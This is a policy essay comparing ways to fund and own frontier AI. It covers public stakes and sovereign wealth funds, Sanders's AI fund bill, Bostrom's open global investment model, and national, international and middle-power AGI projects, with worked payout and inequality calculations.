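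Supporters of breaking up the leading AI companies want to protect democracy at home, but a country with small developers could fall behind one with large ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments might grow their industries faster in an AI boom because they can make their citizens save more and ignore environmental rules. If so, even well-designed limits on American companies could shift power towards countries with fewer limits.

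MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip supply chain across several democracies, and keeping frontier AI available to many users. No single company or government could then cut off all the others. This would reduce concentration among those democracies but do nothing for countries outside the group. The democracies would also have to agree before a crisis, because a country that already has a large lead would have little reason to share it.

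## Would public stakes in AI companies share out control as well as profit?

A public stake in an AI company would give people a share of its profits, but they would gain control only if the shares carried votes and somebody used them. The US government, for example, owns 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on the board. Its "golden share" in US Steel, by contrast, pays no dividends but lets the president veto plant closures and some other decisions.

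OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, a state fund that would hold AI shares and pay the public from the returns. This plan looks more like the Intel deal, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public commission to hold half the votes. Payments to the public would be small unless it owned a very large stake. At late 2026 valuations, a 5% stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic would pay each American about $16 a year.

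### What the US government already owns

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has announced 43 deals that give the government shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later). Mint, citing the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the spending at about $30 billion by late October 2026. Fourteen deals are in chips, at least 16 are in metals and other materials, and several are in quantum computing. None of the deals Mint describes is with a frontier AI developer.

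The largest chip deal is with Intel. In August 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for its stake, mostly by converting grants it had already promised the company, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. But the government could put pressure on Intel without owning shares. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that the chief executive resign.

The value of the stake has swung widely. It rose to as much as $61 billion in 2026, almost seven times what the government paid, and then fell to about $41 billion, which still left a paper gain of about $32 billion. If the government had paid out 4% of the stake's value each year, every American would have received about $7 at the peak and $5 after the fall.

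Analysts quoted by Mint think the legal authority for many of these deals is untested. The CHIPS Act, which supplied much of the Intel money, provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees but doesn't expressly mention buying shares. Supporters rely on broader wording in the Act that also allows "other transactions". Critics can point out that in 2018 Congress explicitly gave another agency, the International Development Finance Corporation, the power to buy shares. A company that has agreed to a deal has little reason to challenge it in court.

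Nobody manages the holdings as a single fund either. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that there are "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Trump ordered a plan for a US sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but departments have continued to make their own deals.

### Three proposals for AI

| | OpenAI's public wealth fund | Sanders's bill | Convergence Analysis paper |
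|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | AI companies donate shares, reportedly 5% | Larger AI companies issue new shares until the public owns half | Governments invest public money |
| Who votes | Not settled | A commission of seven | The government or its fund, with anything from a minority to a majority |
| Who gets paid | American households | Everyone in the United States, directly and through public services | Citizens, in a way each government would choose |
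| Status | Under discussion | Introduced in June 2026 | A research proposal |

The fund OpenAI proposed in April 2026 would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to households. In June, Trump confirmed that officials were considering stakes in AI companies, and CNBC reported that they had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). The figure of a 5% stake in OpenAI emerged in July (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*).

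Altman wants other companies to contribute too, but they may not agree. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* cites a source who told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. When TIME asked Trump in autumn 2026 whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might". Even if OpenAI gave the government shares, paying the returns to households would require a law, because only Congress can authorise spending from the Treasury.

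*Lead, Own, Share*, a Convergence Analysis paper shared on LessWrong in July 2025, proposes that states use sovereign wealth funds to buy stakes in compute, its suppliers and frontier AI developers. It compares stakes of different sizes and argues that the funds would give democratic states more influence than regulation alone. A state with an oil surplus could buy such stakes fairly easily. The United States runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow, and 5% stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $138 billion. If it borrowed at 4% and the fund paid out 4%, interest would use up the entire payout.

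### What Sanders's bill would do to AI companies

Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would have to give the Treasury new shares until the public owned half the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, reducing an investor's 10% stake to 5%. A company with $199 million in receipts would give up nothing, so a small developer would have a good reason to stay below $200 million.

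The bill covers data centres, chips, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) names Tesla, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to pay. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work within 90 days of the bill becoming law. For comparison, the American telephone company AT&T took about two years to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982.

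The bill would also make it harder for developers to raise money, because the Treasury would receive a free share for every new share a company sold. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it public, and sells $10 billion of new shares. It is now worth $110 billion. The Treasury owns $55 billion of that and the new investors $10 billion, so the earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. In effect, half of the money raised has gone to the public. On the $213 billion that Anthropic raised in 2026, the public's half would have been about $107 billion.

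Some existing investors might also have to sell their stakes, because the bill forbids any entity with a non-AI business from holding an AI company. If that covers minority stakes, Amazon and Google would have to sell their shares in Anthropic, and pension funds might have to sell theirs too.

In return, the public would gain power through the commission, which would vote all the public's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. Shareholders could not sue these directors for putting public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. The Treasury would also receive half of each class of shares, including the special classes that founders use to keep control. If Meta's separated AI company kept Meta's present share structure, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from about 61% to about 30%, and the commission would hold 50%.

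American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the bill would override company bylaws and the votes that boards or shareholders normally hold before issuing shares. That is true, but without such a provision the founders could refuse to issue the shares. Companies would almost certainly argue in court that the government was taking their property without the compensation the US Constitution requires.

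Another clause would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave. That would stop it from running a cartel, but might also stop it from making all the developers pause together. The clause could therefore block what Sanders wants most, since he argues in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office's announcement, that Americans must be able to slow AI down.

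Congress would have to pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, or Sanders would need to introduce it again.

### What a public stake would pay each American

Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. A 5% stake in both would be worth $137.5 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, it would distribute $5.5 billion among roughly 343 million people, or about $16 each. The table makes the same calculation for other stakes:

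| Public stake | Value | Payout at 4% | Per person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2026 | $62 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | $137.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $16 |
| 5% of six large AI companies | $800 billion | $32 billion | $93 |
| All of OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | $2.75 trillion | $110 billion | $321 |
| Half of the AI companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $816 |

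Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March, the latter according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding*. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* estimates the $800 billion figure for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Sanders's office estimated the $7 trillion figure.

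Alaska's oil fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Even if the public owned all of OpenAI and Anthropic, a 4% payout would give each American less than a third of that. For a 5% stake to match Alaska's payment at the same payout rate, the two companies would have to be worth about $170 trillion, well over what the world produces in a year. Alaska can pay more because its fund has over $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or more than $100,000 each, while a 5% stake in the two companies at their current value would be worth about $400 per American.

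Sanders plans to pay out 5% of the fund each year, or about $1,020 per person if the fund is worth $7 trillion. Reason's headline gives this as $1,000 a month, but that would use up nearly three-fifths of the fund every year. The $7 trillion estimate is probably too high, since investors would pay less for shares in companies that the bill had broken up and put under public directors.

A public fund would also have to turn its shares into cash. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends, and the large technology companies pay out well under 1% of their value each year. If the companies in Sanders's fund paid 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion a year and need another $315 billion to make its payments. To raise that by selling shares, it would need more than two and a half times what investors put into Anthropic's record listing, and the sales would gradually reduce the public's votes. The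 commission could instead vote for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on chips and research. Selling 4% of a 5% stake each year would likewise shrink it to about 3.3% after ten years.

Hill and Menke think OpenAI's plan is too small because they read it as a fund the government would eventually use up. If the government sold a tenth of the original $800 billion in shares each year and share prices rose 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade. They compare this with a national debt on course to pass $48 trillion by 2030. That comparison is harsh on a fund meant to pay dividends, but they are right that a permanent fund would be more useful to later generations.

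It is more useful to compare the payouts with the wages that AI might replace. Prospect, a British magazine, notes that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. The $5.5 billion payout would replace about 0.05% of that, and Sanders's $350 billion about 3%. The fund would be worth most if AI companies grew enormously while wages fell, which is when people would most need it. But even if the companies became ten times as valuable, the payout would rise only from $16 to $160 per person.

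### Can a government regulate a company it profits from?

A government that owns shares in an AI developer loses money when a safety rule lowers their value. Prospect suggests that Altman may see 5% of OpenAI as a small amount to give up for protection from regulation, or for a ban on Chinese competitors. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that public ownership makes companies more likely to influence the government, and proposes separate means of sharing profits and controlling companies.

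Governments already have some of this conflict because they tax profits. The US federal government takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable corporate profit. A 5% stake would give the public a claim on about 4 cents of the rest, and a 50% stake nearly 40 cents. Shares also make the cost of a strict rule more visible, because their price can fall the day the government announces the rule. Tax revenue falls later, and developers that make losses pay little tax.

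If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, the yearly payment from a 5% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would fall from $16 to about $14, and few voters would care. The payment Sanders proposes would fall by about $100 per person, or $400 for a family of four. A public stake large enough to matter to household budgets would therefore give voters a reason to oppose strict rules.

A stake in only one developer also creates a conflict of interest. If OpenAI gave the government shares and Anthropic didn't, officials who awarded contracts or reviewed new models would have a financial reason to favour OpenAI. A fund could avoid this by owning the same percentage of every leading developer, but it would then profit from anything that helped the whole industry, including weak competition.

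Prospect and Schneier on Security use Norway as a warning because it still supports oil production while presenting itself as environmentally responsible. But Norway's dependence on oil comes mainly from taxes, licences and its 67% stake in the oil company Equinor, not from its sovereign fund's small holdings in foreign oil companies. Norway therefore shows the danger of relying on one industry for public money, whether through shares or taxes.

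### Non-voting shares, independent managers and payout rules

Non-voting shares would stop politicians from running AI companies through shareholder votes. They would not make the government a stricter regulator, because it would still lose money when share prices fell. They would also deny the public a share of control, which Sanders wants as well as a share of the profit.

A golden share gives the government some control over a company but no share of its profit. In September 2025 the US government used its golden share in US Steel to keep an Illinois plant working after the company planned to stop supplying it with steel. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government block the release of a dangerous model, and because the share would pay nothing, officials would have no financial reason to be lenient. But it could also let a president put pressure on the company without having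 to publish evidence or follow a procedure set out in law.

An independent manager would separate the people who hold the shares from those who write the rules. Sanders's commissioners would serve five-year terms, could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for them for five years after leaving. The president could dismiss them only for misconduct or failing to do their work. This protection may be weak, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two other agencies who had similar protection while their legal challenges continued.

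The appointments would also be political. The president would choose every commissioner from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader or the Speaker of the House. No more than four of the seven could belong to one party, but a party that held the presidency and both chambers could still choose a majority.

A fixed payout rule would make it harder for politicians to spend the fund before an election. Sanders's bill sets the payout at 5% of the fund's average value over one year. A sharp fall in AI shares would reduce payments almost immediately, whereas a five-year average would spread the reduction out. Alaska uses a five-year average to decide how much may leave its fund, but its legislature still decides how much of that goes to residents. Each resident's payment fell from $3,284 in 2022, which included one-off energy relief, to $1,312 in 2023.

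### State ownership in Norway and Singapore

Norway and Singapore have both tested these protections for decades. In *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs*, the legal scholar Omarova uses Norway as her model of the state as an investor and Singapore as her model of the state as an entrepreneur.

Norway's parliament sets the framework within which the finance ministry and central bank run the country's sovereign wealth fund. An outside council advises on which companies to exclude on ethical grounds. The government may generally spend only the fund's expected return, which still covers nearly a fifth of the government's budget.

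Omarova thinks a large shareholder like Norway's sovereign wealth fund can change how companies behave. The fund persuaded the Italian company Eni, for example, to end its onshore oil operations in the Niger Delta. But in November 2025 Norway's parliament stopped the fund from excluding more companies on ethical grounds during a review of its ethical rules, after the finance minister warned that the rules could force it to sell its shares in companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet.

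Norway's sovereign wealth fund would be hard to copy for American AI. It invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government regulates few of the companies it owns shares in. An American AI fund would mostly own shares in companies that the US government regulates. Norway also spreads its oil wealth across thousands of companies to make the country less dependent on one industry. A fund that held only AI shares would increase Americans' dependence on AI. The fund could make its income safer by selling some of its AI shares and buying shares in other industries, but it would then have fewer votes in the AI companies.

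Singapore is closer to the American case because it owns large stakes in companies that it also regulates. Temasek, its state holding company, owns a little over a quarter of DBS, the country's largest bank. In 2023, after repeated failures of DBS's online services, the financial regulator barred the bank from buying new businesses for six months despite the state's stake.

Temasek's managers make their own investment decisions, but Singapore's president must approve board appointments. The government can spend up to half of the expected long-term return on its reserves, which include Temasek. In *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, Ma (2026) cites Singapore to argue that a well-designed fund can avoid the conflict between owning companies and regulating them. He wants governments to reinvest some of the returns in national capabilities instead of paying everything out.

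Singapore's experience is encouraging, but one party has governed the country since 1959, and the prime minister's wife ran Temasek for most of the period from 2004 to 2021. Its rules may therefore have worked partly because of political stability that the United States lacks.

Omarova doubts that a sovereign wealth fund is always the best tool for ambitious industrial policy, because such funds usually invest surplus money for profit, often abroad. She proposes a National Investment Authority that would combine features of development banks and state holding companies. It could finance new infrastructure as well as own shares. Such an authority might suit a government that wants public compute, but a government that mainly wants to share AI profits could use ordinary corporate tax without having to manage any companies.

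## Should frontier AI belong to open investors, one state or several states?

Only open investment already pays for frontier AI. Investors in many countries have been able to buy Anthropic shares since November 2026, while no government openly runs a frontier developer and no group of governments has paid for one. But these investors have gained a share of the profits and very little control, and control is the main reason a state would want its own frontier AI.

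### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build AGI and that people, funds and governments all over the world be able to buy their shares. Investors would provide the money, the companies would decide what to build, and the host government, most likely the United States, would regulate them. Either a company or its host government could stop a dangerous model, whereas in a government project only the government could.

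In its fullest form, the model would work like this:

- Each foreign country, including rival powers, could own up to perhaps 20% of the company.
- Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a common safety framework could buy shares with extra votes.
- The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell, ideally in laws and treaties.
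- The company would spread its data centres over several countries, so that no single government could seize them all.

Bostrom thinks wide ownership would help protect the company, because influential people at home and abroad would lose money if a government seized it. Rival states would also have less reason to race, since they would profit from the leader's success. He admits this would not make them give up their own projects at present.

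He leaves open whether there should be one company or several. Several companies would compete on price, while a single company could pause for safety tests without losing a race. The host government could help a single company by restricting its competitors' access to chips or by letting it take over those competitors.

The world has moved towards this model since Bostrom described it, because Anthropic and SpaceX have both sold shares to the public. But the US government has not promised to leave either company alone.

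In a later version of the paper, Bostrom argues that property rights protect foreigners better than agreements between governments do. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. But in 1946 Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. A foreign shareholder, however, can sue in an American court, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. This protection is incomplete, since American emergency laws let the government freeze foreigners' assets.

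The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed a bigger gap, because Anthropic's foreign users lost the model even though its foreign investors kept their shares. Bostrom accepts that a host government might restrict sales abroad, but says foreigners would at least still share in the profits. Those profits would help an investor such as MGX, but not a hospital abroad that relied on the model.

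### Is open investment less unequal?

Bostrom compares the models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. His alternative is a project owned by the United States, which has 4.2% of the world's people. He assumes, generously, that every American has an equal stake in it and that nobody else has any. The coefficient then follows in four steps:

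1. Line up everyone in the world from the smallest stake to the largest, and plot the share of the project that people up to each point own. This is the Lorenz curve.
2. The first 95.8% of people own nothing, so the curve stays at zero. It then rises in a straight line to 100% over the last 4.2%.
3. The area under the curve, B, is a triangle: ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021.
4. The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B = 0.958, or about 0.96.

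Bostrom uses ownership of the world's shares to gauge how unequal ownership would be under open investment. He estimates that the Gini coefficient for shares is 0.90 to 0.92. Standard databases don't measure it, so he starts from the coefficient for all wealth, 0.89, and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth.

If a fraction p of the world's people owned everything in equal shares, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − p. A coefficient of 0.91 is therefore as unequal as 9% of people owning everything in equal shares, and 0.96 is as unequal as 4% doing so. Most of humanity would own almost nothing under either model.

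Bostrom's estimate may also be too low. Rich countries have about 16% of the world's people. If they owned all the world's shares and divided them as Americans do, with the richest tenth holding nearly nine-tenths of the value, the Gini coefficient of share ownership would be at least 0.96. People in other countries own shares too, which brings the figure down, but it could still be close enough to 0.96 to remove most of his model's advantage.

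The calculation also measures inequality in wealth, not in votes. If a handful of people hold a share s of the votes, and the coefficient for the remaining votes is G, the coefficient for all votes is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − G). Anthropic's seven founders cast about 61% of the general vote when they agree. If the other votes are distributed as unequally as Bostrom estimates shares are (G = 0.91), the coefficient is 1 − 0.39 × 0.09, or about 0.96. Votes in Anthropic would then be about as unequal as votes in his American project. A poor American could vote for the government that ran a national project, but people without savings have no vote in a company, wherever they live.

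Bostrom replies that governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and that taxes on the profits would pay for public services. But 1% of Anthropic costs about $15 billion, more than a tenth of Kenya's annual GDP. He also acknowledges that most of the tax on a company's profits normally goes to its home country. His stronger points are that open investment spreads ownership across many countries, and that an American project might not treat all Americans equally.

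### Objections to open investment

In *Open Global Investment*, Algon (2025) sorts the published criticisms into three groups: the model won't work, it won't do enough, and it will have bad side effects.

Open investment may not work because governments can break their promises to investors. China limits foreign investment and has a lot of control over its companies, and even the United States may be unable to make a convincing promise. Bostrom answers that this makes the model less likely, not less desirable. This is a large concession, because practicality is one of his main arguments for the model. He adds that strong demand for US government bonds shows that investors still trust the country to pay its debts. But a government would have much more to gain by seizing a company that had built AGI than by defaulting on a bond.

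Other critics think the model changes too little. It has no specific defence against an AI that escapes human control, and one commenter on the paper argued that companies tend to benefit whoever runs them, even when many people own the shares. Bostrom points out that the host government can add safety rules, and that officials misuse their positions too. But voters can eventually remove a government, while Anthropic's public shareholders can't remove any director while the founders keep their special share.

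Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom's model rewards founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom thinks that taking money retroactively from people who followed the existing rules would be wrong, and that moral criticism is a better response. He would accept higher taxes on enormous gains, such as an extra 10% on those above $1 trillion. He also accepts that his model isn't meant for people who want to stop AGI altogether.

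### A national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a Manhattan Project-style race to AGI, the best-known official proposal for a national project. Taxpayers would pay and the executive branch would make the decisions, but companies would do much of the work. The commission wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority for scarce supplies. It did not say how much the programme should cost.

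The main argument for a national project is security. A government can vet staff, guard the model against foreign spies, and put the country's chips and electricity into one effort. It can also stop domestic companies from cutting corners to beat each other.

The Manhattan Project only partly supports this argument, because its secrecy failed to stop Soviet espionage and kept many of the people who should have overseen the project from knowing about it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949. As Bostrom points out, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

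A government can get much of this security without owning the developer. Bostrom compares AI developers with arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin, which are private companies under close government control. Officials work inside their factories, staff need security clearances, and the government can demand priority for its orders and limit foreign investors' access to information. The risk of espionage is therefore a better argument for strict rules than for a state project.

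The main argument against a national project is that it could enable abuse of power by making a coup by the head of government easier. It would also remove the limited check that private developers provide when they can refuse government requests, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's.

### How likely is an American project?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely a government project is. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the three-hour workshop, in which participants made private estimates, discussed them and then revised them. They did not have to agree.

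The forecast is about who would build the first AI that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. In principle, researchers could test for this speedup by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which was which.

A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and also acquired the finished model to use as it wished. An order like the one against Fable 5 would not count, because it blocked access to a model Anthropic had already built.

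On average, participants gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire this system first, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by 2035. Their average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The experts' average was 40% and the forecasters' 28%. The 34% was made up as follows:

| What the government does | Probability |
|---|---|
| Leads a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
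| Hires one private contractor | 9% |
| Builds the system in its own laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalises a company partway through | 4% |
| Uses the law to compel a company | 3% |

Participants gave only a 7% chance to nationalisation and legal compulsion combined. They thought the government would prefer arrangements that let it use the private sector's talent. If a government-led project succeeded, they gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it. Multiplying that average by the average chance they gave to such a project succeeding gives about a 16% chance of a successful project under military or intelligence control.

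The organisers also gave participants data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government led 78% of the megaprojects and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of the advances in AI. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which of these categories AGI most resembles. The discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate, and eleven people are a small group, so the width of the interval is more informative than the 34%.

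### An international project

The most detailed recent design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress. The author tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, mainly because it could slow down at dangerous moments and would prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence.

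The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found the project with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. The design leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

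The table applies Forethought's division of shares to a project that costs $70 billion a year, the funding threshold for late 2026. Founders pay in proportion to their shares.

| Shareholder | Share | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $36.4 billion |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | $10.5 billion |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% | $16.1 billion |
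| All countries that follow the rules | 10% | Nothing |

The last group receives its shares free, so the others would have to contribute another $7 billion. The American payment alone would be about 18% of the federal research budget. Forethought also wants training runs three to ten times larger than private companies would carry out, and expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Paying 52% of that in one year would take about 1.6% of US GDP, twice NASA's share at the peak of Apollo.

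Only countries would vote, in proportion to their shares. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

The second condition matters because the United States could end up with two-thirds of the votes by itself. If companies and individuals bought all of the 23% on sale, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%. Forethought's draft treaty requires only the two-thirds vote, so it would need to add the founders' condition to keep a check on the United States.

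Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half the data centres would be outside the country, and every founder would have access to a switch that could shut the data centres down and would hold an encrypted part of the model. Bostrom objects that staff from many countries would make it harder to keep the model secret. He also thinks a treaty would take longer to set up than a company.

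The hardest part would be persuading the United States to join. Joining would let it share costs and get reliable access to chips and foreign researchers. Other founders could also threaten to withhold supplies, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. Forethought admits that such threats are unlikely today, but thinks countries would behave very differently if their leaders believed AGI was close.

### What members paid for CERN and Intelsat

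Supporters of international projects usually point to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, or to Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model.

| | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1954 | 1964 |
| First cost shares | France and Britain 23.84% each, West Germany 17.70%, Italy 10.20%, eight smaller members 24.42% | United States 61%, Western Europe 30.5%, Canada, Australia and Japan 8.5% |
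| Votes | One per country | In proportion to investment |
| Cost | Roughly $1.5 billion a year now | $200 million planned at first, about $2 billion in today's money |

CERN's members pay according to the size of their economies, and Germany now pays about a fifth, but each member has one vote. A country that paid 52% of an AI project would be unlikely to accept the same vote as New Zealand, so Intelsat's rules fit better. Under Intelsat's first agreement, important decisions needed a total vote 12.5 percentage points larger than the American share, so both the United States and other members had to agree.

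Intelsat also shows that a dominant member may give up power over time. From 1973, members' shares depended on how much they used the network, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s. But satellites gave no country the kind of lead that AGI might, so the United States had less to lose by sharing them.

Intelsat launched its first satellite less than a year after its founding agreement, while CERN took 14 years to switch on its largest particle accelerator after approving it. An AI project would have to move at least as fast as Intelsat. Neither organisation had a monopoly, and the Soviet Union set up its own satellite network. Both were also cheap compared with frontier AI, since CERN's yearly budget would pay for about two weeks of Anthropic's compute.

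### Could middle powers pay for their own project?

The suspension of Fable 5 made some people in allied countries want a frontier model that the US government couldn't switch off. In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) describes how the EU, Canada and Australia could start building one and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join. He argues that none of these governments could fund it or withstand American pressure alone. He had been sceptical of the idea, and accepts that some readers will take his plan as proof that it could never work.

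Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. That averages about $125 billion a year if the coalition starts at once, and about $175 billion a year if it starts a year late.

Whether the coalition passes the funding test depends on how urgent its members think the project is:

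| Source of money | Per year | $47 billion | $70 billion | $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the research budgets of EU governments, Japan, Britain and South Korea | $26 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Leicht's project | $125 billion | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Canada and Australia would add perhaps $2 billion to the first row. The second row is about 0.5% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, a slightly larger share than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year. Middle powers could therefore afford a frontier developer in an emergency, but rearranging their research budgets would not be enough to fund it.

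*A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development*, a Paris Peace Forum memo by the Canadian AI institute Mila, an Oxford research group and others, is more optimistic. It argues that a coordinated group of countries can still afford frontier training costs. Such a group could afford a single training run, but not to stay at the frontier. The memo also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. However, many of those who come from these countries may work in California, and Negele and colleagues found that few of the top researchers work in Europe.

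*Middle power AI agency*, from the American think tank Brookings, argues that no coalition can match what the largest American technology companies invest. A coalition needs only one developer, so it wouldn't have to match all of them. But the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative*, so a coalition that took two years to agree would face about 12 times the cost.

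These countries have committed much less so far. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Anthropic spends that much on compute in under three days. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports that Canada is also investing $1.6 billion in the Canadian developer Cohere. That would cover about two weeks of Anthropic's compute spending. Both sums would cover even less if they are in Canadian dollars, as they probably are.

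LawZero is trying to develop a new kind of AI that is safe from the start, so its supporters are betting on an approach different from the leaders'. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* recommends similar bets, for example on robotics, and recommends that the EU trade access to its AI gigafactories for access to other countries' computers. A cheaper method could let middle powers catch up without passing the funding test. But unless the middle powers kept the method secret, American companies could use it too, with many more chips.

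Middle powers are also starting to coordinate on rules. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for controls on frontier models. The statement was only a call to action, and Britain did not sign it. The paper also reports that Canada's AI minister wants like-minded countries to build AI together as well as govern it.

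Even a rich coalition could fail. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls if they leave, and he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He therefore wants members to commit most of their money, staff and computing capacity at the start. The United States could also refuse to export advanced chips to the coalition. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines in return, but withholding them would also cut the supply of chips the coalition needs.

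### The three models compared

The models overlap in practice. The commission's national project would pay private companies, and Forethought's international project would sell shares to investors. The table shows each model in its simplest form.

| | Open global investment | National project | International project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Private investors, state funds and other shareholders worldwide | One country's taxpayers | Several governments, perhaps with private investors |
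| Who decides | The company's board and founders, within the host country's rules | The national government | Member governments, usually in proportion to what they pay |
| Main strength | It already raises enough money and spreads profits across borders | One authority can impose strict security and stop a race at home | Members can stop any one country from controlling the AI |
| Main failure | Foreign owners get little control and can lose access to the models | One leader may gain too much power | Members may take too long to agree, pay too little or leave |
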